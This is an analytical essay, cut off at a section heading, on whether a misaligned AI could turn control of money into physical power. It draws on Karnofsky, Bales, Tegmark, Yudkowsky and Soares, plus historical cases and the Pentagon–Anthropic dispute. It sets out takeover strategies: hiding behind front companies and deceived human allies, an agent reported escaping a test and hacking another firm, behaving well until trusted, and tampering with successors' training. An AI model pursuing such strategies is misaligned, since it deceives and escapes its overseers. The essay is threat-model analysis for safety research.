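# Whether control of financial flows would give a misaligned AI physical power

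## Money, enforcement and physical power: the terms of the question

Some AI risk researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI system could one day take power from humanity. Their arguments usually concern misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. One difficulty for these arguments is that an AI system is software running on computers in buildings that people own, supply with electricity and can enter. A common answer is that an AI that could earn or direct enough money might rent computing power, hire people and buy sites and machinery, and so gain the physical capabilities it lacks without a body.

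The main objection is that a bank balance or title deed is worth something to its holder only while banks, courts and ultimately police treat it as valid, and all of them can stop doing so. Governments already freeze accounts and seize property, even from human owners with good lawyers. A third view is that ownership matters little, because an AI working inside a bank or a ministry directs other people's money with their permission and needs no property of its own.

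The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the terms mean. "Controlling money" and "having power" each cover several things, and an AI could have some of them without the others.

### What a bank balance is

McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), in *Money in the modern economy*, an introduction from the Bank of England, describe money as a special type of IOU that everyone trusts other people to accept. They list three main types: currency, bank deposits and central bank reserves. Most money is bank deposits. A deposit of £2 million is an entry in a bank's records showing that the bank owes the customer £2 million, rather than a pile of notes set aside for that customer. Reserves are similarly what the central bank owes to commercial banks.

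Suppose a small company, Harrow Storage, buys a warehouse for £2 million. Harrow banks with Bank A and the seller with Bank B. Harrow's director tells Bank A to pay. Bank A checks that the director is entitled to give the instruction, that the account holds enough money, and that neither party is on a sanctions list. It then takes £2 million off Harrow's balance. Bank B has no reason to owe the seller an extra £2 million unless it gets something in return, so the central bank lowers Bank A's reserve balance by £2 million and raises Bank B's by the same amount. Bank B then credits the seller. The three institutions have completed the payment by changing four balances, without moving anything physical.

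Clearing establishes who owes what after a payment or trade. Settlement is the final transfer of the money or asset. A real-time gross settlement system, the usual route for large payments, settles each payment individually as it arrives. Other systems collect payments into batches. If Bank A's customers owe Bank B's customers £10 million over an afternoon, and Bank B's customers owe £8 million in return, clearing reduces the batch to one debt of £2 million, which Bank A settles in reserves.

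In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026), Davidovic and Tourpe of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) describe settlement as execution with irrevocable legal finality, and warn that people may find errors difficult or impossible to reverse after that point. This finality protects the transfer, but not the recipient's hold on the money afterwards. Bank A cannot take back the £2 million if Harrow changes its mind. The seller now has a claim on Bank B, but the next morning a court can order Bank B to freeze it, or order the seller to pay an equal sum back.

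### Owning, directing and blocking

The plainest kind of financial control is owning a balance, as Harrow did before it bought the warehouse. For an AI this is also the most awkward kind. An AI system is not a legal person, so a bank balance that served its purposes would belong in law to some company or human being. (Cryptocurrency, which moves on the instruction of whoever holds the right cryptographic key, is a partial exception.)

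An AI can also direct money that belongs to someone else when it has a delegated role, which is a job people have given it along with the access and authority the job requires. A system that manages a large company's cash might move more money in a day than Harrow will ever earn, while owning none of it. It controls that money only while the company keeps it in the job, and only within the company's permissions.

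Blocking payments is different because it can only prevent purchases. A fraud filter that declines a transfer can keep Harrow from buying a warehouse, but it cannot buy anything itself. The block works only if nobody overrides the filter or pays by another route.

### What AI systems already do with money

AI already directs and blocks payments, and blocking is the older use. Davidovic and Tourpe trace AI in payments back to the 1980s, when American Express used hand-written "if–then" rules to help authorise credit. In the 1990s card companies turned to neural networks, programs that learn statistical patterns from data, to score transactions for fraud. Throughout this period, people still initiated the payments and the software assessed them.

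AI's role in blocking payments has grown. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a large international bank whose systems monitored more than 80 million signals a day. The bank added an AI agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to stop them. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, partly because of the agent's work. The agent therefore has a large say in which payments fail, but human analysts must, at least formally, approve every rule before it takes effect. The case study does not cover how closely they review each rule as proposals accumulate.

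Algorithmic trading is decades old, and its name can suggest more autonomy than it involves. A conventional trading algorithm takes in prices and other data and can only produce orders to buy or sell, however fast or profitable it is. A general-purpose agent built on a language model can plan a task in several stages and use whatever software tools its operator connects to it, so one system might analyse a market, pay an invoice and negotiate with a supplier. The Financial Stability Board found that systematic trading firms and large asset managers widely used older forms of machine learning, but it found little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously. Firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare instructions for trades.

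AI systems do have general abilities, however. Davidovic and Tourpe report work by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, in which generative AI systems with no specialised training in cash management did the job of a bank's cash manager. They kept a precautionary buffer, put urgent payments first and weighed the cost of holding cash against the cost of delay.

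Agents that pay for things are newer still. The Atlanta Fed's *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Payments* (2025) describes tools from Mastercard and Visa that let an AI agent handle a purchase from finding the product to checking out. Davidovic and Tourpe add Amazon's "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other companies' websites, and a checkout inside ChatGPT. They describe adoption as early and limited. They also propose a three-layer design for keeping such payments safe. In the top layer, agents interpret what the user wants and plan how to get it. A middle layer of fixed rules checks each proposed payment against a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to do and how much it may spend. Only payments that pass this check reach the bottom layer, settlement, where agents typically have no part. Davidovic and Tourpe present this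 as a design principle, not a description of every system in use.

Regulators have become warier over the same months. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The board also dropped its draft recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason as humans do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Policymakers had already seen an OpenAI agent escape a controlled test in July and hack another AI company, Hugging Face.

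### Power to act and power over people

"Power", like "money", can mean more than one thing. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales starts from the loose sense common in writing on takeover, in which power is whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Money is clearly power in this sense, and Bales thinks it plausible that many goal-driven AI systems would try to get it for that reason. The loose sense combines two ideas: power-to, the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do.

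If one party gains illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, the other necessarily loses something. Power-to can increase without anyone losing. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients are better off too. Bales therefore rejects the quick argument that AI will gain power and so humans will lose it. The argument equivocates, because its premise is about power-to while its conclusion needs power-over. More careful versions avoid this mistake by arguing that an AI gathering resources might take scarce ones that people need, or might use what it has gathered to get power over them.

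Wages fall somewhere between the two. An employer gets people to do things they would not otherwise do, but they agree to it and benefit from it. Bales discusses a view that such power is not domination if the worker benefits, but prefers a stricter view on which the employer must also be acting for the worker's sake. Either way, Bales notes, an AI that grew wealthy and hired people need not make their lives worse and might improve them. The case for expecting large-scale disempowerment is simplest if force serves an AI better than trade. Bales doubts that it necessarily does, because people under attack would fight back with the help of any AI systems they still controlled.

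According to Bales, power over humans is worth having only for an AI that is strong enough to get it but weak enough to need human labour or fear human interference. Bales calls this the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. An AI that hires people to act for it in the world is in that zone by definition, because it would not need them if its own machines could do everything.

None of this is evidence that money would give an AI much power. Bales assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks what would follow for humans. The question here is how they might acquire physical power, and whether money would be enough. Physical power is the ability to make people and machines act in the world, including when others resist. Overcoming that resistance is most of the difficulty. A company with a paid-up lease can fill a building with computers, which is power-to, but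 keeping them running after a government has ordered them switched off requires power over the people who have come to unplug them.

### Five steps from money to physical power

Turning financial control into physical power, or "conversion", takes five steps. To illustrate them with Harrow's warehouse, suppose that a misaligned AI now effectively runs Harrow, and the human director signs whatever it recommends.

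1. *Get money.* Harrow sells software that the AI writes. Customers pay, and Bank A comes to owe Harrow £2 million.
2. *Keep it.* The balance has to last until there is something to buy. In the meantime Bank A can freeze the account, a tax authority or a creditor can make a claim on it, and the director can start reading what comes up for signature.
3. *Spend it.* Harrow makes the transfer described above. It also needs a seller willing to deal with it and a land registry that will enter it as the owner.
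4. *Hold what it bought.* If squatters move in, Harrow goes to court and bailiffs or police remove them. If the electricity company cuts the supply without cause, Harrow sues. It has no guards of its own and has never needed any, because it relies on enforcement: the courts, police and armed force that make ownership and contracts hold against someone who resists.
5. *Use it against resistance.* The authorities find out what the machines in the warehouse are doing and order a shutdown. The police who would have removed the squatters are now at the door for Harrow, and the entry in the land registry is no help against them. What counts is whether anyone inside keeps working, and how quickly the people outside agree to act.

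Ordinary owners seldom get as far as the fifth step. The state enforces their property rights, so owning a thing and being able to use it against opposition feel the same to them. An AI whose goals the state would reject would lose that backing as soon as somebody noticed, and could then own a thing without being able to use it. Timing therefore matters a good deal. If the AI could do what it wanted with the warehouse before anyone objected, it would never have to take the fifth step, and Bales's point about trade gives it a reason to keep everyone content for as long as possible.

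The steps best describe an AI that owns the money it uses. An AI in a delegated role starts at the third step, because its employer already has the money and keeps it safe. But whatever the AI buys belongs to the employer, who can dismiss the AI. An AI that blocks payments takes none of the steps. Any physical effect it has comes from what other people can no longer buy, and lasts until they find a way around the block. Finding one would be harder if AI systems in many other roles turned on their operators at about the same time.

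## The case that money can buy what an AI without a body lacks

People who think money could make a misaligned AI dangerous expect it to pay people to do physical work, just as a director can have a warehouse filled with computers without ever visiting it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out a detailed version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AI systems want to take over, that they cooperate with each other, and that each is about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, and then asks whether they could win.

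Karnofsky accepts that if AI systems were obviously trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. The systems would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without interference. They might win over human allies with promises, deception or threats, and give them valuable inventions and ways of making money. The allies would then rent servers and buy property in their own names. Karnofsky thinks the authorities could find the headquarters very hard to detect because it would officially belong to people.

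Harrow Storage fits this pattern, except that its director is an ally without knowing it. In Karnofsky's version, the AI systems have to rely on money only until their site is dangerous enough to make a government hesitate. As long as the ownership looks ordinary, the state protects the headquarters as it would any other building, so the AI systems don't have to defeat the police. Meanwhile they earn more, buy more computers, build factories and develop weapons. Eventually the site has enough destructive potential, and enough human allies, that governments are deterred from attacking it, just as they are deterred from attacking many small countries today.

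The plan is weakest between when the site starts to look suspicious and when it becomes dangerous to attack. Karnofsky thinks ambiguity would help protect the AI systems during this period, because outsiders might see them gathering resources and behaving badly without seeing how far the plan had gone. The systems could also spread themselves over several sites, including computers whose owners suspected nothing. Both ideas are plausible, but a site has to grow before it can deter an attack, and growth makes it harder to hide.

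Money matters more to a misaligned AI if people have not yet adopted AI widely. Karnofsky thinks the most likely future is one in which companies already use AI systems throughout the economy, perhaps to run robots and military drones, and the systems mainly lack a safe place to coordinate from. He also considers a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers, so the AI has to buy nearly everything it needs. He describes this world with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who can rent enough computing power can run many AI systems and use their earnings to run more. One escaped system could start this process, and its activity might look from outside like a few people renting servers for a trading business.

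### How many AI workers, and at what price

Karnofsky's AI systems are no cleverer than people, so their advantage has to come from numbers. He takes his framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing a human-level system would need. He assumes 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run it. A developer that has just finished training still has the computers, and can use them to run copies:

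10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The same amount of computing could therefore run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts that at over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

These assumptions date from 2022 and concern a system arriving around 2036. They put the compute needed to run the system at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and changing that figure alone to match hers would cut the result to about 30 million copies. Karnofsky points out that Cotra's central assumptions taken together would give a larger number, because they also require more compute for training. The result depends on the ratio of training compute to running compute. If a human-level system took only 10²⁶ operations to train and the same compute to run, the initial workforce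 would be about 30,000, the size of a large company. Money matters more to the argument in that case, because the AI would have to buy or rent far more computers to gain an advantage in numbers.

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* (2022), a long critique of Karnofsky's essay, uses a 2021 price of one dollar for 10¹⁷ operations and suggests that computing costs halve every 2.5 to 4 years. Combining those figures with Karnofsky's running cost gives the price of an extra copy, as follows.

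| | At 2021 prices | In 2036, if costs halve every 4 years | In 2036, if costs halve every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for a year | $32,000 | $2,300 | $500 |
| Copies that $1 billion a year could pay for | 32,000 | 430,000 | 2 million |
| Training the system once | $10 trillion | $740 billion | $160 billion |

Karnofsky suggests that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, software engineer or trader. A copy that earned $100,000 a year could pay for three copies at 2021 prices, and more than forty at either 2036 price. This is why he expects the population to grow quickly once copies can earn money. But the calculation assumes that the millionth copy would still earn what a scarce human expert earns now.

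### What money does in the takeover stories

The idea is older than Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI far more intelligent than people, with what he called "cognitive superpowers". As Karnofsky summarizes them, these include the abilities to improve itself, hack, manipulate people, plan better than they can, develop weapons that overpower armies, and quickly generate vast wealth for itself or for human allies. An AI with all of these powers would hardly depend on money. Karnofsky removes the superpowers to make the argument easier to accept, so his version relies more on money.

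Money plays the largest role in the story that opens *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, which the magazine Nautilus ran as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). A secretive group of employees, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it off the internet. Prometheus first earns money through small online tasks. Every dollar the Omegas spend on rented computing brings in more than two, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. Once they earn about $1 million a day, tasks start to run out, and the Omegas cannot earn more without attracting attention.

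To earn more, the Omegas then turn to films and series, which need no factories. They reject the stock market because they expect better returns from selling their own products. Within a month the films and series bring in $10 million a day, and after three months over $100 million. The Omegas spend the money on data centres owned by shell companies, and on engineers, scientists, lawyers and journalists. Later they pay for schools and health care, donate to politicians and help friendly parties win elections. By the end, an alliance funded by their companies has taken over most of the work of governments.

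The Omegas rarely need force, because most people like what they are doing. The courts enforce their contracts and patents throughout, and the Omegas have largely chosen who runs the state before anyone has a reason to turn it against them. This comes close to Bales's suggestion that an AI might do better by trade than by attack. But the Omegas, who decide what Prometheus may do, are humans who can own companies, sign leases and appear in court. A misaligned AI would need people to do these things for it, and would have to keep them from finding out why.

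Money is much less prominent in the plot of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, judging by notes from AI in Context, a team that adapted the story for video. The notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quote passages in which Sable, an AI belonging to a fictional company called Galvanic, influences its own later training, breaks into Galvanic's systems to replace a smaller model with one it prefers, and builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. The story also includes a global pandemic. The steps in the quoted passages depend on access to computers and on scientific ability.

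On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the story an illustration and say that Sable follows one route among many. Their case rests on the abstract arguments earlier in the book, so showing that Sable could not have bought some particular thing would do little to weaken it. Because these stories are illustrations, none of them is evidence that money would work. They show what an author thinks an AI would need and how much of it the author lets the AI buy.

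### Why money might buy more than it does now

Some people already have more money than the Omegas earn in their first year, and they often fail to get what they pay for. The essayist L Rudolf L argues that money readily buys factories and data centres but is surprisingly bad at buying exceptional work. A version of this argument became part of the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started Blue Origin, two years before SpaceX was founded. Blue Origin had much better funding for most of its history, and by the time of the essay it had almost as many employees, 11,000 to SpaceX's 13,000, but SpaceX still beat it decisively.

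L Rudolf L attributes this to the difficulty of hiring. Buyers who know little about a field struggle to judge who is good at it. Outstanding people are rare, and many of them care more about a project than about pay. AI labour would ease these problems. Once one AI system proves to be an excellent researcher, anyone with enough chips can run a thousand copies, and the copies will not turn down dull work. L Rudolf L concludes that money will buy results far more easily than it does today, while people whose influence comes from their work will lose that influence.

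The worry in that essay is that today's rich will become impossible to displace, but the reasoning also applies to a misaligned AI. An AI that can copy itself does not have to recruit a research team, so it can spend its money on computers, buildings and physical work. It also avoids revealing its plans to a large number of talented strangers. If the Blue Origin story is a fair guide, hiring is where a rich newcomer would otherwise get stuck.

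This has limits. Governments and rival companies could also run a thousand copies of a star researcher, and they have far more money. The copies for hire are also willing to help because developers trained them to be. A misaligned AI could not count on other AI systems to help it, and might have to rely on copies of itself.

Cheap AI labour lowers the price of mental work, which is what Karnofsky's AI systems sell. If anyone can rent a capable copy for $32,000 a year, few customers will go on paying $100,000 for the same work. An AI's money would buy more, but it would be harder to earn. Karnofsky's AI population can still grow, since the amount of work may expand enormously as its price falls, but not at the rate implied by today's salaries.

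### Getting rich before everyone else catches up

Trading could bring in money despite falling wages, since a trader needs no customers and makes no product, but most of the profit would disappear once many similar AI systems were looking for the same mispriced assets. Karnofsky mentions trading several times as a source of income. Its profits depend on being better informed or quicker than the other side, which will also be using AI. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* gives the first developer of human-level AI between six months and two years before others deploy something similar.

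The sums involved are also small next to the world economy, whose annual output the critique puts at $100 trillion. An AI that made $1 billion a year from trading would have done extremely well for a new firm, but its income would be 0.001% of that output. Karnofsky claims, however, that a relatively modest amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a huge population of AI systems. On the figures in the table, $1 billion a year would pay for between 32,000 and 2 million copies, which is a serious organisation but far short of hundreds of millions. The AI might get even less for its money, because investors who saw human-level AI coming would already have bid up the price of chips, energy and land.

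Inventions could be worth much more than trades, but they take longer to make money. The critique points out that someone has to refine a physical product through several designs, find components, test it, get regulatory approval and sell it. In pharmaceuticals this has taken 10 to 15 years. Competitors would meanwhile lobby to hold the new company back. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* cites Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Its technology basically works, but it will still need years to expand until most taxis are driverless.

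Defenders of the argument have two decent replies. First, as the critique itself concedes, a company with valuable inventions could raise money years before it had a product by borrowing against them or selling shares. Second, in Tegmark's story, human research is slow largely because of trial and error, whereas Prometheus already knows the next step, so progress depends on how fast people can learn and build. Nobody knows whether a real AI could skip that much experimentation, and even if it could, someone would still have to do the building.

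*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* (2026) looks at which occupations an economy devoted to producing robots would need to automate, and finds that heavy-industry trades dominate the list. Once the designs exist, research ability barely affects how fast production can grow. So even with the unlimited research talent that L Rudolf L expects money to buy, an AI would still be paying human construction and factory workers for some time. These workers are much easier to hire than rocket engineers, but they can also stop coming to work, and the AI would need them for longer than the stories tend to allow.

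Another objection in the critique is that probably no one could manage hundreds of millions of new workers, since even a thousand office staff need careful organisation. This objection seems weaker because it applies mainly to human employers. The critique accepts that research may be easy to divide into separate tasks and that AI systems could supervise each other.

### A headquarters that the state builds

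The critique calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but disputes his account of how the AI would get its headquarters. This is its strongest objection to the idea that money can buy what an AI without a body lacks.

According to the critique, training the first human-level system would be so expensive, at $10 trillion in 2021 prices or even a few hundred billion dollars by 2036, and so important to national security that a government would probably pay for much of it. The critique also predicts that the United States and China will be in an open race by then, each afraid of theft and sabotage. Both would have reason to do their research at protected sites, like the American nuclear laboratories or the Soviet Union's closed cities. Such a site would have its own power supply and missile defences, and its staff might live apart from the rest of society and put national interests above everything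 else.

If the AI systems inside the site turned out to be misaligned, they would already have a physical base, without having needed trading profits, a front company or a human ally to get it. Outsiders might also struggle to tell whether the site was protecting the AI from spies or shielding it from oversight.

A site like this has the physical defences that a warehouse bought through a front company lacks, but the state controls them. The soldiers at the gate will keep out foreign forces, but the government can order them to go in and cut the electricity. An AI there would be safe as long as its overseers trusted it or could not agree that something was wrong. Harrow's warehouse is in much the same position, though it is less fortified.

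Karnofsky can accept most of this, because his essay doesn't treat buying property as the only route. It also describes AI systems that use a company's servers as their headquarters while fooling the company into thinking they are hard at work, and AI systems that already operate enough military equipment to defend some territory. He expects them to combine methods. Money is then one useful resource among several, which is a less striking claim than that money would be enough, but easier to defend.

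### Karnofsky's more recent view

By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at the AI company Anthropic, and he discussed the subject again in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in getting AI systems to coordinate, especially systems from different companies. He also thought that people might be able to make takeover "really hard or basically impossible" while AI was roughly at human level, as his 2022 arithmetic assumed. But he thought people would be in serious trouble if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons, and particularly if the systems were far more capable than humans.

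The argument about money depends partly on whether AI systems act together, because how much wealth helps in a conflict depends on how much the other side has. In 2022 Karnofsky assumed that they would, so all their earnings could be used against humanity. In a 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he described a different possibility, in which safe AI systems outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check. The safe systems would also earn money and run on computers, so a rogue group with a billion dollars a year would face opponents with the same skills and much larger budgets.

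He has also changed his mind about the best strategy for a misaligned AI, and now thinks it would ideally do nothing wrong at all. The AI would be helpful and honest, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more, so most of its gains would come from their trust. On this view, secretly buying property looks like a bad risk, because someone might notice each purchase. In the interview he still mentions the headquarters as a "safe space" where an AI could make deals with other AI systems, but he does not describe the AI buying it.

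Waiting is risky for a misaligned AI because developers keep replacing their models, and the next one may have different goals. An AI that expected to be replaced within months would have a reason to acquire something its developer did not control, and money of its own might then be worth the danger. Karnofsky thinks such an AI would do better to interfere with the training of its successors to make them more like it or more willing to cooperate.

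## The case that wealth without enforcement can be taken away

An AI that secretly bought itself a headquarters would still have to keep it once people objected. The main objection to the stories in which money leads to power is that it could not, because the people objecting would also control the police. In steps, the argument is:

1. Ownership holds against someone who resists only if somebody enforces it.
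2. People control enforcement, through the courts, police and armed forces of their states.
3. Once an AI is openly hostile, those people will stop protecting its property and try to take it.
4. They will be able to find the property and show that it belongs to the AI.
5. The AI cannot buy or build enough force to stop them.
6. So an openly hostile AI loses what it owns.

Critics dispute different premises. Premise 4 is false if nobody can trace the AI's property, and premise 3 is false if a government shelters a hostile AI for its own reasons. People who expect machines to replace soldiers doubt premise 5 and, in the longer run, premise 2. A few writers question even premise 1, because they think owners mostly respect each other's property out of self-interest. The conclusion also applies only to an openly hostile AI, not to one that behaves well until it no longer needs the courts.

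### Who defends a fortune

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the historical sociologist Charles Tilly traced the relation between money and force in Europe over a thousand years. Capital accumulated in cities, where merchants and bankers lived, while rulers with soldiers held the means of coercion. Rulers needed loans and taxes to fight wars, and merchants needed protection.

For a long time, money could buy force. Tilly describes the period from roughly 1400 to 1700 as one of "brokerage", in which rulers hired mercenaries through contractors and borrowed from financiers to pay them. Venice and Genoa had little land and few people, but they could rent fleets and armies that large kingdoms had to take seriously. Their advantage faded as states such as France and Britain began to tax their whole populations and recruit armies from them. No city could hire enough soldiers to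 match those armies, and in 1797 Venice surrendered to Napoleon without a serious fight.

Premise 5 was therefore often false in 1500 but has mostly been true since about 1800, largely because states changed how they raise armies. Tilly's history also gives a reason to doubt that states always seize the wealth of rich owners, since a ruler who wanted to borrow again had to leave the lenders something to lend.

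In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues that all very rich people have to defend their wealth, and he classifies them by who defends it. Warring oligarchs, such as medieval barons, keep their own armed men. Ruling oligarchs, such as the senators of the Roman Republic, govern together and defend their property collectively. In a sultanistic oligarchy, such as Indonesia under Suharto, one ruler controls the weapons and protects the other rich people for as long as it suits him. In a civil oligarchy, such as the United States, laws and courts protect property. The rich there have given up their arms and spend money on lawyers and accountants who protect their income from tax.

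Winters distinguishes property claims, which owners must defend themselves, from property rights, which a state defends for them. An AI that owned things through companies in a modern state would be much like a civil oligarch, who hires lawyers to protect his wealth but has no armed force. If the state turned against the AI, its property rights would become mere claims, and it would quickly have to become a warring oligarch, defending its property by force against a state that already had an army. Under a sultanistic ruler, the AI would have to please only one person, but it could lose its property if that person changed his mind.

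### Yukos, the East India Company, Equatorial Guinea and Wagner

Four cases show how human owners have fared when they needed force. They are famous rather than representative, and none involves an AI.

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. Forbes put his fortune at about $15 billion early the next year. He controlled Yukos, which produced roughly a fifth of the country's oil, and he gave money to opposition parties. On 25 October 2003 armed officers boarded his jet at an airport in Novosibirsk and arrested him. The tax authorities then sent Yukos bills that eventually totaled more than $20 billion. In December 2004 the state auctioned the company's main oil producer for $9.35 billion to a previously unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

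Yukos had a security department, and Khodorkovsky could have afforded thousands more guards, but they could not have kept the oil flowing through state-owned pipelines or made a Russian court reject the tax bills. The guards' loyalty never mattered, because nobody asked them to fight. Other Russian oligarchs kept their fortunes by staying out of politics, which suggests that the state was reacting more to Khodorkovsky's opposition than to his wealth.

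The Russian state had less power over Yukos's assets abroad. Yukos managers outside Russia kept some of them out of the state's hands for years, and in 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion. The award is itself a property claim, and because Russia refused to pay, the shareholders have had to ask the courts of other states to enforce it.

The East India Company is the best evidence against premise 5, because it began as a trading business and built an army. Elizabeth I chartered the company on 31 December 1600, and a charter of 1661 allowed it to make war on non-Christian rulers. In June 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, captured its settlement at Calcutta. The company retook the town and then conspired with local bankers and one of the ruler's commanders. At the Battle of Plassey in June 1757, much of Siraj ud-Daulah's army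 did not fight. In 1765 the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, so Indian taxpayers now paid for its soldiers. Estimates of its army in 1803 range from about 200,000 to 260,000 men.

Money here bought an army, and it also bought the disloyalty of the other side's army. But the company never held this power independently of the British state. When it ran short of cash in 1772 it had to ask for help, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to supervise it. Its soldiers mostly stayed loyal for a century. In 1857 most of the Bengal Army, the largest of its three armies, rebelled, and the next year Parliament transferred the company's territory and troops to the Crown. The company petitioned against the change but did not fight it. (Its European soldiers did protest, since nobody had offered them a bounty for changing employers, and about 10,000 of them took a discharge.)

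Distance partly explains why the East India Company overcame a hostile ruler in Bengal but gave way to a hostile Parliament in London. Its enemies in Bengal were divided and London was months away by sea, while Parliament sat where the company's directors lived and its charter had force. An AI that wanted to repeat the company's success would need a state willing to give it the same kind of licence for a very long time.

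The men who plotted a coup in oil-rich Equatorial Guinea in 2004 had money and fighters but no authorisation from any state. Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, planned to overthrow President Teodoro Obiang and install an exiled politician. South African intelligence learned of the plan and warned Zimbabwe and Equatorial Guinea. On 7 March Zimbabwe arrested Mann and about 70 other men in Harare, and Equatorial Guinea arrested an advance party. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, later pleaded guilty to breaking South Africa's anti-mercenary law by helping to pay for a helicopter, and was fined 3 million rand, then about $500,000. Mann spent more than five years in prison before Obiang pardoned him.

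The plotters found fighters easily, but the plan leaked before anyone could learn whether the men would stay loyal in battle. A hired force has to include many people who know at least part of the plan, and any of them can reveal it. An AI that hired soldiers would have the same problem.

Wagner, Yevgeny Prigozhin's Russian mercenary company, got much further. In June 2023 the defence ministry told Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with the ministry, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of them. On 23 June he began a mutiny. His men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and sent a column to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. Regular troops did little to stop them, but no large unit joined them. On 24 June Prigozhin accepted a deal that the president of Belarus had negotiated, and turned back. He died in a plane crash two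 months later.

Vladimir Putin said after the mutiny that the state had paid Wagner's fighters 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. The force still followed its commander, Yevgeny Prigozhin, against the state. An AI therefore cannot assume that the people it pays will fight for it. But the mutiny also counts against premise 3, which assumes that soldiers will act promptly when a state tells them to, because many soldiers waited on 24 June to see what would happen. If Prigozhin had been able to pay and supply his men without the defence ministry, he might have had longer to find allies.

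### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A state can also act against a rich company without seizing anything, as the United States did in 2026 with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Anthropic's government contracts barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from the later court opinion. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The determination also bars military contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

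Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, so the company had to challenge them in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked one designation on 26 March, but in April the appeals court refused to pause the other. According to MeriTalk, the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to obtain AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the same judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

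Anthropic won the California case in August. The government replied that the win did not affect the other designation because the two were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks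 the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

On the whole this supports premise 3. A disagreement over contract terms was enough for the government to act within a week of the meeting, and Anthropic's money paid for good lawyers but did not exempt it. The measure was mild, though, because the government only stopped buying from Anthropic and told its contractors to do the same in their defence work. It took no action against the company's bank accounts, offices or computers. A court might also treat an AI that had attacked people very differently from a company that obeyed every ruling.

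The department had decided that Claude was a national security risk but still gave itself up to 180 days to remove it, because it was already using Claude so widely. Anthropic's wealth did not cause the delay.

### Keeping an AI's money where a court can reach it

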